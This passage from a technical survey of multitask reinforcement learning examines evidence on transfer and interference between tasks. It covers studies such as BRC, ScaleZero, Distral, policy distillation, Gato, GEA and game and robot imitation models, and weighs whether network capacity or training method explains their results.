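- The critic is very large, with about 256 million weights in the standard version. Normalisation and connections that skip layers keep its training stable.
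- The critic predicts probabilities for 101 possible levels of return instead of a single number. The method also rescales each task's rewards by the largest return so far, which reduces task dominance.
- Every task has its own code of 32 numbers, which the agent learns along with everything else. The actor and the critic receive this code as an input, and there are no separate output layers.

The study covers 283 tasks in five groups, including humanoid robots, robot hands and Atari games. In each group, the multitask agent's average performance was as good as the specialists' or better. On 20 difficult humanoid tasks, it needed about half as much practice per task as the best single-task method to reach the same performance. It also needed one-fortieth as many gradient steps in total, because each step trained it on many tasks at once.

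On the nine humanoid tasks, enlarging the networks stopped helping specialists at about 64 million weights but was still helping the multitask agent beyond 250 million. Nauman and colleagues attributed about 60% of their method's total improvement to the larger critic, one of its three parts. Conflicting gradients also became less common as networks grew, so large networks may not need gradient projection.

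This result seems to fit the capacity hypothesis, but another comparison in the same study points to training. Nauman and colleagues also tested a version with a separate output layer for each task instead of task codes, and it beat the specialists only when the network was large enough. The version with task codes beat the specialists at every size they tried, so even the smaller networks must have had enough capacity for all nine tasks, at least with that slightly different design.

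The effect of adding tasks is also hard to reconcile with a general shortage of capacity. Nauman and colleagues trained agents on three, six or nine humanoid tasks and measured performance on the three that all the agents shared. Performance on those three rose with the number of training tasks, most clearly in the largest networks, whereas competition for capacity should have lowered it. Smaller networks seem to have gained less from the additional tasks, so capacity may still limit positive transfer.

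All these humanoid tasks use the same body. When Nauman and colleagues mixed different robots, tasks helped each other in some cases but not others, and they say they can't yet predict when.

### One agent for 26 Atari games

In each of three recent experiments, researchers trained one agent on the same 26 Atari games, with far less practice than IMPALA had. The games are a harder test than the humanoid tasks because they have so little in common. The BRC study includes one of these experiments, and Pu and colleagues ran another with ScaleZero, their mixture-of-experts agent. *Mixture-of-World Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the third, in which the agent learns to simulate the games and practises inside its own simulations.

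The table gives human-normalised scores. The medians for BRC are calculated from its scores on individual games.

| Agent | Size of shared network relative to each specialist's | Mean, shared agent | Mean, specialists | Median, shared agent | Median, specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRC (Nauman and colleagues) | Equal | 84.9% | 66.7% | about 45% | about 34% |
| ScaleZero (Pu and colleagues) | 8 times | 39% | 38% | 16% | 21% |
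| Mixture-of-World Models (Zhang and colleagues) | 13 times | 110.4% | 114.2% | 37.7% | 42.5% |

BRC is the only one of the three whose specialists are the same size as the shared agent, and it has the best result for the shared agent. But the shared agent's lead is less general than the averages suggest. About four-fifths of the difference in the mean comes from Boxing, where the specialist learned nothing and the shared agent scored 45 points, nearly four times the human score. The specialists were ahead on 14 or 15 of the 26 games, depending on how one reads a specialist score that appears to be a misprint. In Bank Heist, for example, the specialist scored 960 and the shared agent 105.

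A network with room for only one game at a time could not have produced these averages. The losses on individual games remain unexplained. Other games may have taken up the capacity these games needed, or the updates from these games may have had too little influence on the shared weights.

ScaleZero roughly matches its specialists, but this is weaker evidence because its network has 366 million weights and each specialist's has 44 million. The ordinary multitask network in the same study, which has no experts, is more informative. It scored below the specialists even though its 160 million weights made it nearly four times as large as a specialist's network, so size alone didn't remove the negative transfer.

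Pu and colleagues also tried adding capacity during training. They froze the weights already learned and attached small sets of new ones for the unsolved tasks. On 18 simulated movement tasks, the method reached the specialists' level with 28.5% less practice than ScaleZero otherwise needed. But it also stopped practising any task the agent had solved, which would save practice even without the new weights.

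Zhang and colleagues' agent also comes close to its specialists, scoring higher on 13 games, lower on 12, and the same on one. Sharing saved space, since the agent's saved file is half as large as all 26 specialists' files together. But the file is still about 13 times as large as a single specialist's, so the result doesn't show whether a network the size of one specialist's could have learned all the games.

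### Expert routing

ScaleZero and Zhang and colleagues' agent both use expert routing, in which a router sends different inputs through different sub-networks, or experts. The router gives each expert a weight. In the standard design, which ScaleZero follows, the layer's output is the weighted sum

$$y = \sum_i G_i(x) \, E_i(x),$$

where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ for input $x$ and $G_i(x)$ is the router's weight for it. In most designs, the router sets all but a few of these weights to zero. An expert with a weight of zero has no effect on the output, so that input doesn't change it during training. Two tasks that always use different experts can't interfere with each other inside them, although they can still interfere in the layers they share.

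Each expert layer in ScaleZero has eight experts and a ninth that is always active. The router picks one of the eight for each piece of input, so a single game can use several experts at different moments. Zhang and colleagues' router, by contrast, receives only the task's code and chooses three of 12 experts for the whole game, so that each expert would receive complete stretches of play. Their agent uses the router's weights only to pick the experts, then concatenates the three outputs instead of adding them.

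Routing helped in both studies. Pu and colleagues tried five kinds of change to their original network on the eight Atari games, including task codes and a method for correcting conflicting gradients. Only the experts produced large, consistent gains. Zhang and colleagues found that scores fell clearly when they reduced the number of experts from 12 to three. Removing the part of the simulator that all games share reduced performance only slightly, while removing the experts reduced it much more. An earlier design without experts did not learn the 26 games effectively, even with several separate image encoders.

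Experts also add weights, so these results do not establish that different games need different mechanisms. The main part of ScaleZero has 255 million weights, of which about 56 million are active at any time. The same part of the ordinary multitask network has 57 million. The two agents also process images differently. A fairer comparison would give the ordinary network as many weights as the experts have in total. When McLean and colleagues did this on Meta-World, the advantage of MOORE's experts disappeared. Neither Atari study reports such a comparison, and the result could be different there because Atari games are much less alike than Meta-World tasks.

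Even if a network with routing outperformed one of equal size without it, the gain might come from easier training. Separate experts protect a game's weights from updates for other games, which would help even if one set of weights could handle every game. ScaleZero's experts could also specialise in kinds of situation that occur in many games, rather than in particular games. The network would then be closer to having one general skill than a separate skill for each game. Researchers could check by disabling one expert at a time and seeing whether performance collapses on a few games or drops slightly on many.

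In Zhang and colleagues' agent, the experts predict what will happen next in each game, and a single actor chooses the actions in all 26. The need for experts is therefore evidence that the games follow different rules, which was already known. The actor could still have learned a separate routine for each game, because it also receives the task's code.

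## Distral: separate policies tied to a shared one

Developers can avoid interference during training by giving each task its own network and combining the networks afterwards. In *Policy Distillation*, Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015) trained a specialist for each of several Atari games and then trained a new network to choose the same actions as the specialists. Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov (2015) developed a similar method in *Actor-Mimic*.

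A network trained on the rewards of three games reached, on average, 83.5% of the scores of specialist networks trained on one game each. A network of the same design that learned by copying the specialists reached 116.9%, although it was only slightly larger than a single specialist. The design therefore had enough capacity for all three games, and the first network scored lower because of how it was trained.

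Copying also removes differences in reward scale. Parisotto and colleagues found it hard to copy the specialists' value estimates, which had very different ranges in different games, so they converted them into action probabilities. Their network learned eight games and was no larger than one specialist's. They describe it as close to expert level on seven, which is generous, since it reached only about 60% of the specialist's score in Crazy Climber and less than 70% in Space Invaders.

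In both methods, the specialists finish training before the copying begins, so they can't learn from one another. *Distral* (Teh, Bapst and colleagues, 2017), short for "distill and transfer learning", also uses a separate policy for each task and a shared policy that imitates them all, but the shared policy guides the task policies while they are still learning.

### The objective

Let $\pi_i$ be the policy for task $i$ and $\pi_0$ the shared policy. Training maximises

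$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}_{\pi_i}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \left( R_i(a_t, s_t) - c_{\text{KL}} \log\frac{\pi_i(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t \mid s_t)} - c_{\text{Ent}} \log \pi_i(a_t \mid s_t) \right)\right].$$

The first term is the task's own reward, the second is a penalty for departing from the shared policy, and the third is a bonus for acting unpredictably. The researcher sets the strength of the penalty, $c_{\text{KL}}$, and of the bonus, $c_{\text{Ent}}$.

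The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another:

$$\text{KL}(\pi_i \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi_i(a \mid s) \log \frac{\pi_i(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}.$$

The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose an agent can turn left or right, and a task policy turns left 90% of the time. If the shared policy turns left 80% of the time, the divergence is about 0.04. It rises to 0.37 if the shared policy turns left half the time, and to 1.76 if it turns left 10% of the time.

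The average of $-\log \pi_i$ is the policy's entropy. Entropy is zero when the policy always chooses the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely, so the third term encourages exploration.

The shared policy appears only in the second term, which is largest when $\pi_0$ gives high probabilities to the actions that the task policies take. For each state, the best choice is their average,

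$$\pi_0(a \mid s) = \frac{\sum_i w_i(s)\, \pi_i(a \mid s)}{\sum_i w_i(s)},$$

where $w_i(s)$ is how often the agent visits state $s$ in task $i$, with later visits counting for less. If one task policy turns left at a junction 90% of the time, another does so 30% of the time, and both reach the junction equally often, the shared policy should turn left 60% of the time.

This averaging limits the harm from tasks that disagree. If one task policy turns left at a junction 90% of the time and the other turns right 90% of the time, the shared policy has no preference there. The penalty then pulls both towards choosing at random, but it doesn't pull either towards the other's preferred action.

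### Why the entropy bonus is needed

Suppose one task is easy, and its policy finds a reliable solution before the other policies have found any reward. Without the entropy bonus, this policy can become almost deterministic, and the shared policy will come to resemble it. The other policies have no rewards to learn from yet, so the penalty draws them towards the same behaviour.

The other tasks' policies may then hardly ever try the actions that would lead to a reward. If the shared policy gives an action a probability of 0.001, a task policy that tries it half the time has a divergence of about 2.8 from the shared policy. The easy task thus dominates the others even if its rewards are no larger than theirs. The entropy bonus counteracts this by keeping every policy partly random, and Teh and colleagues can adjust it separately from the strength of sharing.

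### The two-column form

The simplest version of Distral uses a separate network for each task policy and another for the shared policy. The task policies share no weights, so an update for one task cannot directly change another task's policy. They influence each other only through the penalty.

Teh and colleagues also tested a two-column version, in which each task policy adds the outputs of two networks:

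$$\pi_i(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\, h(a \mid s) + \beta f_i(a \mid s)\big).$$

The shared column $h$ scores each action for all tasks, and the shared policy uses only these scores. The task column $f_i$ adjusts them for task $i$. The constants are $\alpha = c_{\text{KL}}/(c_{\text{KL}} + c_{\text{Ent}})$ and $\beta = 1/(c_{\text{KL}} + c_{\text{Ent}})$. This form follows from the objective, because the best task policy for a fixed $\pi_0$ is proportional to $\pi_0^\alpha$ times a factor that grows exponentially with each action's advantage.

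Suppose the shared column scores "forward" at 2 and "turn" at 0, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. If the task column adds nothing, the agent moves forward 73% of the time. At a junction where the task requires a turn, the task column can contribute −3 to "forward", which lowers the probability to 12%. So the task column only has to learn where the task departs from common behaviour, and every task can immediately use anything the shared column learns. The drawback is that rewards from all the tasks now change the shared column's weights, so the tasks' gradients can conflict there.

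### Two rooms and a corridor

Teh and colleagues illustrated the method with a grid of two rooms joined by a corridor. Each task has a different goal square. The agent earns 1 for reaching it, and loses 0.1 at every step and 0.5 for walking into a wall. The Distral agent learned significantly faster than agents that learned each task separately.

In the corridor, some tasks require the agent to go left and others right. If the shared policy depended only on the agent's position, these directions would tend to cancel out. But it also receives the agent's previous action, and an agent that has just moved left in the corridor usually needs to keep going left, wherever its goal is. The shared policy learned to keep moving in the same direction, and hardly ever moved up or down there.

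The shared policy doesn't receive the current task's goal, so its action probabilities are the same wherever the goal is in the far room. It gets the agent through the corridor, and the task policy has to find the goal.

*Distill Knowledge in Multi-task Reinforcement Learning with Optimal-Transport Regularization* (Le and Ta, 2023) independently tests Distral in three other grid worlds. In the first, every task had to use a long zigzag corridor, and Distral's average return was 4.4, compared with 1.5 for separate agents. In the second, a maze whose goals required conflicting routes, Distral averaged 0.1 and separate agents −0.7. The third world was two unconnected mazes with a goal in each. An agent that started in the wrong maze could only avoid walking into walls, so the tasks had very little else in common. Distral still did better, with −4.6 against −7.6.

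These averages come from six runs whose results vary widely, so the small difference in the second world could easily be due to chance. The result in the third is more informative about Distral, because it suggests that sharing can help even when the tasks have no common route to a goal.

### Three experiments in DeepMind Lab

Teh and colleagues then tested Distral on three sets of tasks in DeepMind Lab, the 3D simulator that DMLab-30 also uses. They compared it with three baselines trained with the actor-critic algorithm A3C: a specialist network for each task, a single network with the same weights for every task, and a two-column network without the KL penalty. On each set, they ran each method four times with each of nine combinations of settings, for a total of 36 runs.

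| Tasks | Diversity | Distral against one shared network | Distral against specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 mazes, each with a fixed layout | Low | Better | Better |
| 4 navigation tasks, with new maps every episode | Medium | Better | Better |
| 8 laser-tag levels, with different maps and opponents | High | Clearly better | Not significantly better |

On the mazes, all four versions of Distral learned faster than the baselines and ended with higher scores. The versions without the entropy bonus learned fastest at first but ended with lower scores than those with it, probably because they stopped exploring too early.

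More sharing helped when tasks were similar and hurt when they were not. The two-column versions did best on the maze and navigation tasks, but the versions with separate networks did better on laser tag, especially early in training. Teh and colleagues attribute this to the separate networks' greater freedom to learn features specific to each level.

Distral was also more reliable. Some runs of the shared network failed to learn the mazes, and others learned at first and then got worse. Teh and colleagues blame interference between tasks, but this comparison doesn't isolate it. For eight tasks, Distral trains nine networks of the same size and the shared baseline trains one, so Distral has far more weights. The tasks' rewards also differed in scale, and Teh and colleagues don't describe correcting for this during training, so some of the failures may have come from task dominance.

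The two-column baseline is a better comparison, since it has as many networks as two-column Distral and lacks only the penalty. It was also unstable, which suggests that the penalty itself made training more reliable.

Drexler uses this study as evidence against easy transfer. The shared network's poor results support that use, and so does Distral's failure to clearly beat specialists on laser tag. But Distral did beat the specialists on the mazes and navigation tasks, so the study also shows that separate policies can benefit from a shared component.

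### What the shared policy contains

A shared policy could contain behaviors that are useful in most tasks, such as walking steadily down corridors. It could also contain a general method of reaching goals, or it could just be a collection of task-specific routines stored in the same network.

Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019), in *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL*, used a similar method and found more habits like the clear one in the grid world. They hid some information from the shared policy, which they call the default policy, so that it could learn only behaviour that is useful without that information. In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to reach a series of targets, but the default policy could sense only the robot's own body, and it learned to walk. The main policy behaved much like the default policy between targets and differed sharply from it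 near each target, where the robot had to stop and turn.

They also trained agents on DMLab-30 with 648 possible actions instead of the usual small set. One version of the default policy received no information and assigned each action a fixed probability, but it still improved learning considerably. It moved forward about 70% of the time and backward about 10%, and tended to turn right, which may have helped the agent explore new maps by following walls. When the agents used the usual small set of actions, which already favours forward movement, the default policy did not improve learning.

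A fixed list of probabilities can't represent how to reach a goal. However, Galashov and colleagues hid goal information from the default policy in many of their experiments, so it unsurprisingly learned habits. They found that the default policy generally helped less when it received the same information as the main policy.

Distral's shared policy in DeepMind Lab receives the same images as the task policies and has a memory, so it could learn more than habits. Teh and colleagues ran it without the task policies on the mazes and navigation tasks. The two-column versions scored highest, because task rewards also trained their shared column directly. We can't tell from the scores whether such a policy learned to approach any goal object it could see, or to recognise each of the eight mazes and follow a different routine in each.

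Distral is also poorly suited to finding a general method, if one exists, because it averages actions. Suppose two task policies use the same planning procedure, but one goal is to the left and the other to the right. Their actions cancel out, so the shared policy captures none of the procedure. Distral's failure to beat specialists on laser tag is therefore weak evidence that the levels need different mechanisms, although its gains are good evidence that tasks share useful behaviour.

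### Distillation since Distral

In robotics, *Efficient Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Cross-Task Policy Guidance* (2025) replaces the single shared policy with a guide policy that learns how to use behaviour from one task in another. *AlphaNIST* (2026) trains one policy on threading, gear meshing and insertion with ordinary PPO, without specialists or distillation. It relies on all three assembly tasks giving the same reward for success.

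Distillation has become common in language-model training, usually in the older order, where specialists train first and a single model then learns from them. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes distilling twelve specialists into one model this way, including ones for mathematics, programming, web search and safety. The student writes its own answer to a prompt, and the specialist for that kind of prompt gives feedback on every token, or piece of text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses the same approach and reports that it largely avoids the performance loss often seen when developers train one model on mixed rewards or merge specialists' weights.

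Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy Distillation*, found a disadvantage of distilling specialists only after they have finished training. They distilled the same teacher into several students, and those whose likely next tokens already resembled the teacher's gained more (correlation 0.89). Specialists that train alone drift steadily away from the model they started from, which makes them harder to learn from.

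The method is similar to Distral. It alternates between training specialists on their own rewards and having them learn from each other, then merges their weights at the end. With two specialists there is no central policy, but with three, the text specialist acts as a hub. The table shows average accuracy for the two-specialist version.

| Method | Image problems | Text problems |
|---|---|---|
| Image specialist | 55.76% | 55.51% |
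| Text specialist | 54.88% | 57.89% |
| One model trained on mixed rewards | 55.69% | 55.48% |
| Image specialist teaches text specialist afterwards | 55.99% | 56.23% |
| Text specialist teaches image specialist afterwards | 56.44% | 56.09% |
| Specialists teach each other during training | 56.97% | 58.76% |

Only the last method beats both specialists on their own problems. The differences are small, but they are in the same direction as Distral's results on mazes.

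Distillation doesn't always prevent one task from dominating. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) reports that feedback from an instruction-following specialist varied several times as much as feedback from a mathematics specialist and dominated the student's updates. The student gained little of the mathematics specialist's advantage until the researchers rescaled the feedback for each domain, much as PopArt rescales returns.

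Some students outperform all their teachers. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), the student keeps learning from task rewards and uses its teachers only to strengthen part of each update. It beat the corresponding specialist on all four reasoning tasks and averaged 58.77, compared with 44.65 for the specialists and 47.68 for a model trained on mixed rewards alone.

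A student may score well on the training tasks without learning anything more general than the separate skills. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this with tasks that required two skills at once. The students reached about 96% of their teachers' average scores on the separate skills, but scored 18–24% lower than the best teacher on the combined tasks. One student improved at both programming and reading long documents, but its score on questions about long programs stayed at 44, while its teachers scored 50 and 58.

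This looks more like a collection of skills than a general method, but copying may not be the cause. Models that Wang and colleagues trained on mixed rewards had a similar gap, averaging 26%, compared with 24% for distillation. In a much smaller experiment, they trained networks on two arithmetic operations and tested them on problems that combined the two. The distilled students levelled off at 80–90% accuracy, and a network trained directly on rewards for both operations eventually overtook them.

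## Gato: transfer between games, robots and text

Copying can also train one network on tasks that have almost nothing in common. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes Gato, a single DeepMind network that plays Atari games, stacks blocks with a real robot arm, captions images and holds simple conversations. It has 1.18 billion weights and trained on 604 tasks, made up of 596 control tasks and eight collections of text and images.

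Gato learned to control games and robots by imitating recordings of other agents, most of which had been trained with reinforcement learning. Its results are direct evidence of what happens when very different tasks share weights, but because Gato itself did not learn from reward, they are only indirect evidence about agents that do.

Imitation rules out two of the causes of harm discussed earlier. Gato uses the same kind of loss on every task, so a game with enormous scores can't dominate training through its rewards. Ray interference can't occur either, because the recordings don't change with the network's performance. Conflicting gradients and limited capacity could still cause harm.

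### How Gato works

Gato is a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, and it predicts the next item in a sequence. Reed and colleagues turn all their data into sequences of tokens. Text becomes pieces of words, an image becomes a sequence of small square patches, and a button press becomes a whole number. A continuous quantity, such as the force at a robot's joint, goes into one of 1,024 bins. An episode of play becomes a long list of observations and actions in order.

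The loss for a sequence of tokens $s_1, \dots, s_L$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{l=1}^{L} m_l \log p(s_l \mid s_1, \dots, s_{l-1}),$$

where $m_l$ is 1 if the token is text or an action and 0 if it is part of an image or another observation. If the recorded agent turned left and Gato gave that action a probability of 0.8, the token adds 0.22 to the loss. At a probability of 0.1 it would add 2.30.

Reed and colleagues kept mainly recordings with returns of at least 80% of what the expert could sustain. Gato has no task label, but in tests it first receives part of a successful demonstration, from which it can infer what to do.

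Gato reached at least half of the expert's score on more than 450 tasks, but its performance varied widely between domains. It averaged 93.2% of the expert's score in BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, and 91.4% in DeepMind Lab, but only 30.9% on the main set of Atari games.

### Four tasks left out of training

*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) distinguishes playing many games with one network from transferring what the network has learned to a new game. To test for transfer, Reed and colleagues left four tasks out of the training data: swinging a pole upright on a cart, the assembly task from Meta-World, collecting apples in the right order in DeepMind Lab, and Atari's Boxing.

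*A Generalist Agent* used a smaller version of the network, with 364 million weights, to save computation. One copy was pretrained on all the remaining data, a second only on data from the same domain as the new task, and a third only on text and images. A fourth had no pretraining. Each copy then trained on between one and 1,000 recorded episodes of the new task.

| New task | Best preparation | Effect of text and images alone |
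|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | All data, followed by same domain | No benefit |
| Assembly | All data, slightly ahead of same domain | Harmful |
| Apples in DeepMind Lab | Same domain (all data added nothing) | Helpful |
| Atari Boxing | No pretraining | No benefit |

These results seem to depend on what the network receives as input. In the cartpole and assembly tasks, it gets numbers describing positions and speeds, so training on images helps little. The DeepMind Lab images look fairly natural, and Reed and colleagues suggest that learning to caption photographs helps there. They think Boxing gained nothing because its images look so different from the rest of the data.

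All four tasks require the agent to work towards a goal over many steps. If Gato had learned one general mechanism for doing this, we might expect pretraining on all the data to help with every task. The failure on Boxing is only weak evidence against such a mechanism, since even a good one is useless to a network that can't interpret the screen.

The evidence is also weak. It covers only four tasks, with three sets of demonstrations for each, and the reported score is the best reached during fine-tuning. The all-data model's small advantage on assembly could easily be due to chance.

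Reed and colleagues had hoped that Gato could learn a new task from a demonstration in its input, without any change to its weights. In early tests, demonstrations did not significantly change its performance in new environments. The cause may be Gato's limited memory, since it can take in only 1,024 tokens at a time, which sometimes covers just a few moments of play.

### Atari with and without the other domains

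Reed and colleagues also trained a network of Gato's full size on just the 51 main Atari games. It beat the average human on 44 of them, while Gato did so on 23. The Atari-only network fell short only on the seven games where the experts that supplied its training recordings were also below human level.

This is clear negative transfer relative to a single-domain network of equal size. Reed and colleagues suggest that a larger Gato would do better, which fits the hypothesis that tasks compete for capacity. But Gato may instead have done worse because it had less training on Atari.

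The 51 games made up 9.5% of Gato's training sequences. Another 10% came from a separate set of Atari games with randomly chosen modes and difficulty. Training lasted a million steps, each with 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens. That is about 524 billion tokens, of which about 50 billion came from the 51 games. The recordings of those games contain about 1.26 billion tokens, so Gato went through them about 40 times.

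Gato thus had plenty of chances to learn from each recording. But if the Atari-only network also trained for a million steps, it went through the recordings more than 400 times. Reed and colleagues don't state how long it trained, so the two networks may have had different amounts of training on Atari even though they are the same size.

A small share of the training data doesn't always lead to poor results. The 254 DeepMind Lab levels together had about the same share as the 51 Atari games, so each level had only about a fifth as much data as each game. Gato still came much closer to expert performance on DeepMind Lab than on Atari. This is probably because 237 of the levels use almost the same map, so training on one helps with the others. There is much less transfer between Atari games.

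Similar tasks also seem to need little capacity. Reed and colleagues trained a network with 79 million weights, about one-fifteenth of Gato's size, to copy specialists on all 50 Meta-World tasks. It succeeded in 96.6% of attempts.

Reed and colleagues compared Gato networks with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion weights, and overall performance improved with each increase in size after the same number of training tokens. The capacity hypothesis predicts this, but the test is again incomplete because it lacks Atari-only networks of each size for comparison.

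A test that needs less compute would be to train the Atari-only network on just 50 billion tokens. If it still beat the average human on 44 games, too little Atari training could not explain Gato's lower score. Without such a test, competition for capacity is a plausible but unproven explanation of the gap.

### Stacking blue on green

Gato's most impressive transfer result comes from a real robot arm. In all of Gato's robot stacking data, the arm places a red block on a blue one. Reed and colleagues collected 500 demonstrations of a new task, placing a blue block on a green one, and fine-tuned Gato on them together with some simulated demonstrations. The fine-tuned model succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 0.5% (1 of 200) for a network trained from scratch on the new task.

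Gato's broad training clearly helped, but the comparison doesn't show which part helped. Unlike the other network, Gato had already been trained on stacking with the same kind of arm, so the Atari and text data may have contributed nothing.

A further experiment in simulation suggests that training on other tasks did not help with stacking. Reed and colleagues pretrained the 364-million-weight network in different ways, then fine-tuned it to stack blocks with unfamiliar shapes. The version pretrained only on stacking did best overall. Even a version pretrained only on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated movement tasks, beat the version pretrained on all the data, both without fine-tuning and with a lot of it.

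### Clusters in Gato's internal states

Reed and colleagues also recorded the network's internal states halfway through its 24 layers on 11 tasks. They averaged these states over stretches of 128 tokens and plotted them in two dimensions with t-SNE, which places similar items close together. States from the same task formed clear clusters, and clusters from related tasks lay near each other. Even the cartpole task, which was not in the training data, landed beside another task from the Control Suite.

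The separate regions in this map may reflect differences in Gato's inputs rather than separate skills. The states also contain information about the network's input, and Atari screens and joint angles are very different inputs. They would probably form separate clusters even if Gato chose its actions by the same method in both cases. An untrained network might produce similar clusters, and comparing it with Gato would show how much of the pattern comes from learning.

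The map shows that the middle of the network contains enough information to tell tasks apart, which it would need under either account. It doesn't show that tasks with neighbouring clusters share a mechanism. As with ScaleZero's experts, disabling parts of the network would be a more direct test.

### A successor that also learned from reward

*From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (Szot, Mazoure and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar agent called GEA. It starts from a model already trained on text and images, then learns to imitate recordings of robots, games and phone use. A 500-million-weight version trained on all domains did better on all five benchmarks than versions trained on one domain each.

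They also repeated the training on all domains three times, apparently changing only the random seed. The table compares these runs with the original results. CALVIN and Habitat Pick are simulated robot tasks, Procgen is a set of video games, and AndroidControl tests phone use.

| Benchmark | One domain | All domains, original result | All domains, average of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALVIN | 35.5 | 48.0 | 43.8 ± 1.2 |
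| Procgen | 23.7 | 24.5 | 27.2 ± 1.8 |
| AndroidControl | 48.9 | 50.5 | 49.2 ± 0.8 |
| BabyAI | 82.1 | 84.7 | 81.7 ± 1.5 |
| Habitat Pick | 54.5 | 57.0 | 49.5 ± 3.3 |

With the repeated runs, CALVIN still shows a large gain and Procgen a smaller one. The gains on AndroidControl and BabyAI disappear, and Habitat Pick shows a loss. Szot and colleagues found much the same pattern when they trained on two domains at a time. CALVIN and Procgen benefited greatly from other domains, while Habitat Pick and BabyAI often suffered.

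Pretraining on text and images mattered far more. Without it, success fell from 57.0% to 9.0% on Habitat Pick and from 48.0% to zero on CALVIN. On Procgen, keeping only the pretrained part that processes images recovered the full score. Much of what transfers to these tasks therefore seems to be the ability to interpret images.

In a second stage, Szot and colleagues trained GEA with rewards on Habitat Pick, Procgen and a household planning task, while continuing imitation training on every domain. They used PopArt to balance the returns. In the full-sized agent, success on Habitat Pick rose from 60.5% to 82.5%, and the average over the domains trained only by imitation rose by one point. But the average human-normalised score on Atari fell from 40.3% to 32.7%, even though Procgen's games resemble Atari's. Learning from reward on some tasks can evidently harm performance on others, even when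 the agent continues to train on those others by imitation.

### Generalist and specialist game models

More recent work on games has found larger benefits from diversity. In *D2E*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2025) recorded people playing computer games and trained a network to infer their key presses and mouse movements from the video. The network doesn't play the games, and it can use frames from up to a tenth of a second after the action, so its task is closer to recognition than to pursuing a goal.

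Choi and colleagues trained a generalist on 20 games and compared it with specialists on six of them. The generalist identified key presses more accurately in all six. Its accuracy was 61.0% in Minecraft, compared with 53.5% for the specialist, and 86.4% in Brotato, a shooting game, compared with 28.8%.

However, the specialists were at a disadvantage. Every network went through its own data five times, so the generalist, with 259 hours of recordings, made roughly 40 times as many gradient steps as the Brotato specialist, which had only about 6 hours. Both started from a model that had to learn new tokens for keys and mouse movements, and the specialist may have had too few steps to learn them.

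The generalist outscored a specialist in one of two games outside its training data. In *Ogu and the Secret Forest*, it scored 27.8% without practice, compared with 11.7% for the specialist. In *Battlefield 6*, it scored 47.8% without practice and 58.6% after fine-tuning, but the specialist scored 62.4%.

Choi and colleagues then trained a model of the same design on the recordings and fine-tuned it to control robots. On LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, success rose from 84.8% without the game data to 96.6% with it. Adding another 1,000 hours of game videos, whose key presses the generalist had inferred, lowered success on LIBERO to 92.2% but raised it on a navigation benchmark from 75.3% to 83.3%.

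In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) show more clearly what transfers between games. They trained a network to imitate players in more than 1,000 games, fine-tuned it on 30 hours of a 3D role-playing game left out of training, and compared it with a network trained only on those 30 hours. Pretraining improved success by a relative 52% on combat tasks and 25% on navigation, but by only 5% on tasks involving mechanics specific to that game.

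These gains suggest that the network learned widely useful skills, since combat and navigation are common to many games. The gains can't come from long-term planning, because the network receives only one frame at a time and Magne and colleagues state that it cannot plan far ahead. Positive transfer to a new game therefore doesn't require a general mechanism for pursuing distant goals.

Habits can also carry over when they shouldn't. *Game-TARS* (2025) describes a game agent that sometimes pressed the space bar to jump even when its instructions named another key, because space was the usual key in its training data. The fix was to change the keys at random during training and list the current ones in the instructions, so the agent had to read the instructions to know which key to press.

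### Robots with different bodies

Combining data from different robots can also cause negative transfer, but the amount depends on the training method. *Conservative Offline Robot Policy Learning via Posterior-Transition Reweighting*, a 2026 paper on robots with different bodies, compares specialists with a single network trained on five sources of data. With plain imitation, the single network's success rate on real robots was 10.8 percentage points lower than the specialists'. The gap shrank to 3.3 points when training gave less weight to ambiguous or low-quality examples.

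*VLAFlow* (2026) reports a similar pattern with about 5,000 hours of mixed robot data. Training only to predict actions tended to cause negative transfer, and adding language or predictions of future images reduced it. The comparison used one network design, so a lack of capacity is unlikely to fully explain the negative transfer.

Researchers disagree about whether a robot model can keep its earlier abilities with language and images. In *TwinBrainVLA* (2026), training on robot data reduced one model's score on POPE, a test of whether it can tell which objects are in a picture, from 88.9% to 0.04%. Mixing in an equal amount of question-answering data did not prevent the decline. POPE consists of yes-or-no questions, and guessing would score far above zero, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (2026)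 found that a suitable mixture of training data helps preserve these abilities, and that varied image-and-language data and data from other robots consistently improved performance on unseen tasks.

Most of these robot and game results come from imitation, but a few recent studies train with reward. In *SEAgent* (2025), an agent trained directly on several computer programs did worse than specialists, but one that first imitated the specialists and then continued with reinforcement learning did better than the specialists combined.

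*Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) found that training a general robot policy with reinforcement learning on many tasks also improved it on tasks outside the training set. Both the number of training tasks and the kind of variety among them mattered. The study identifies learning a critic as the key to this improvement as tasks become more diverse, although Joshi and colleagues found the most conflict between tasks in the critic. Improvement on unseen tasks would be expected if the policy had learned a single competence, but better grasping or steadier movement could also produce it.

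## Interference when language models are trained by reinforcement on several domains

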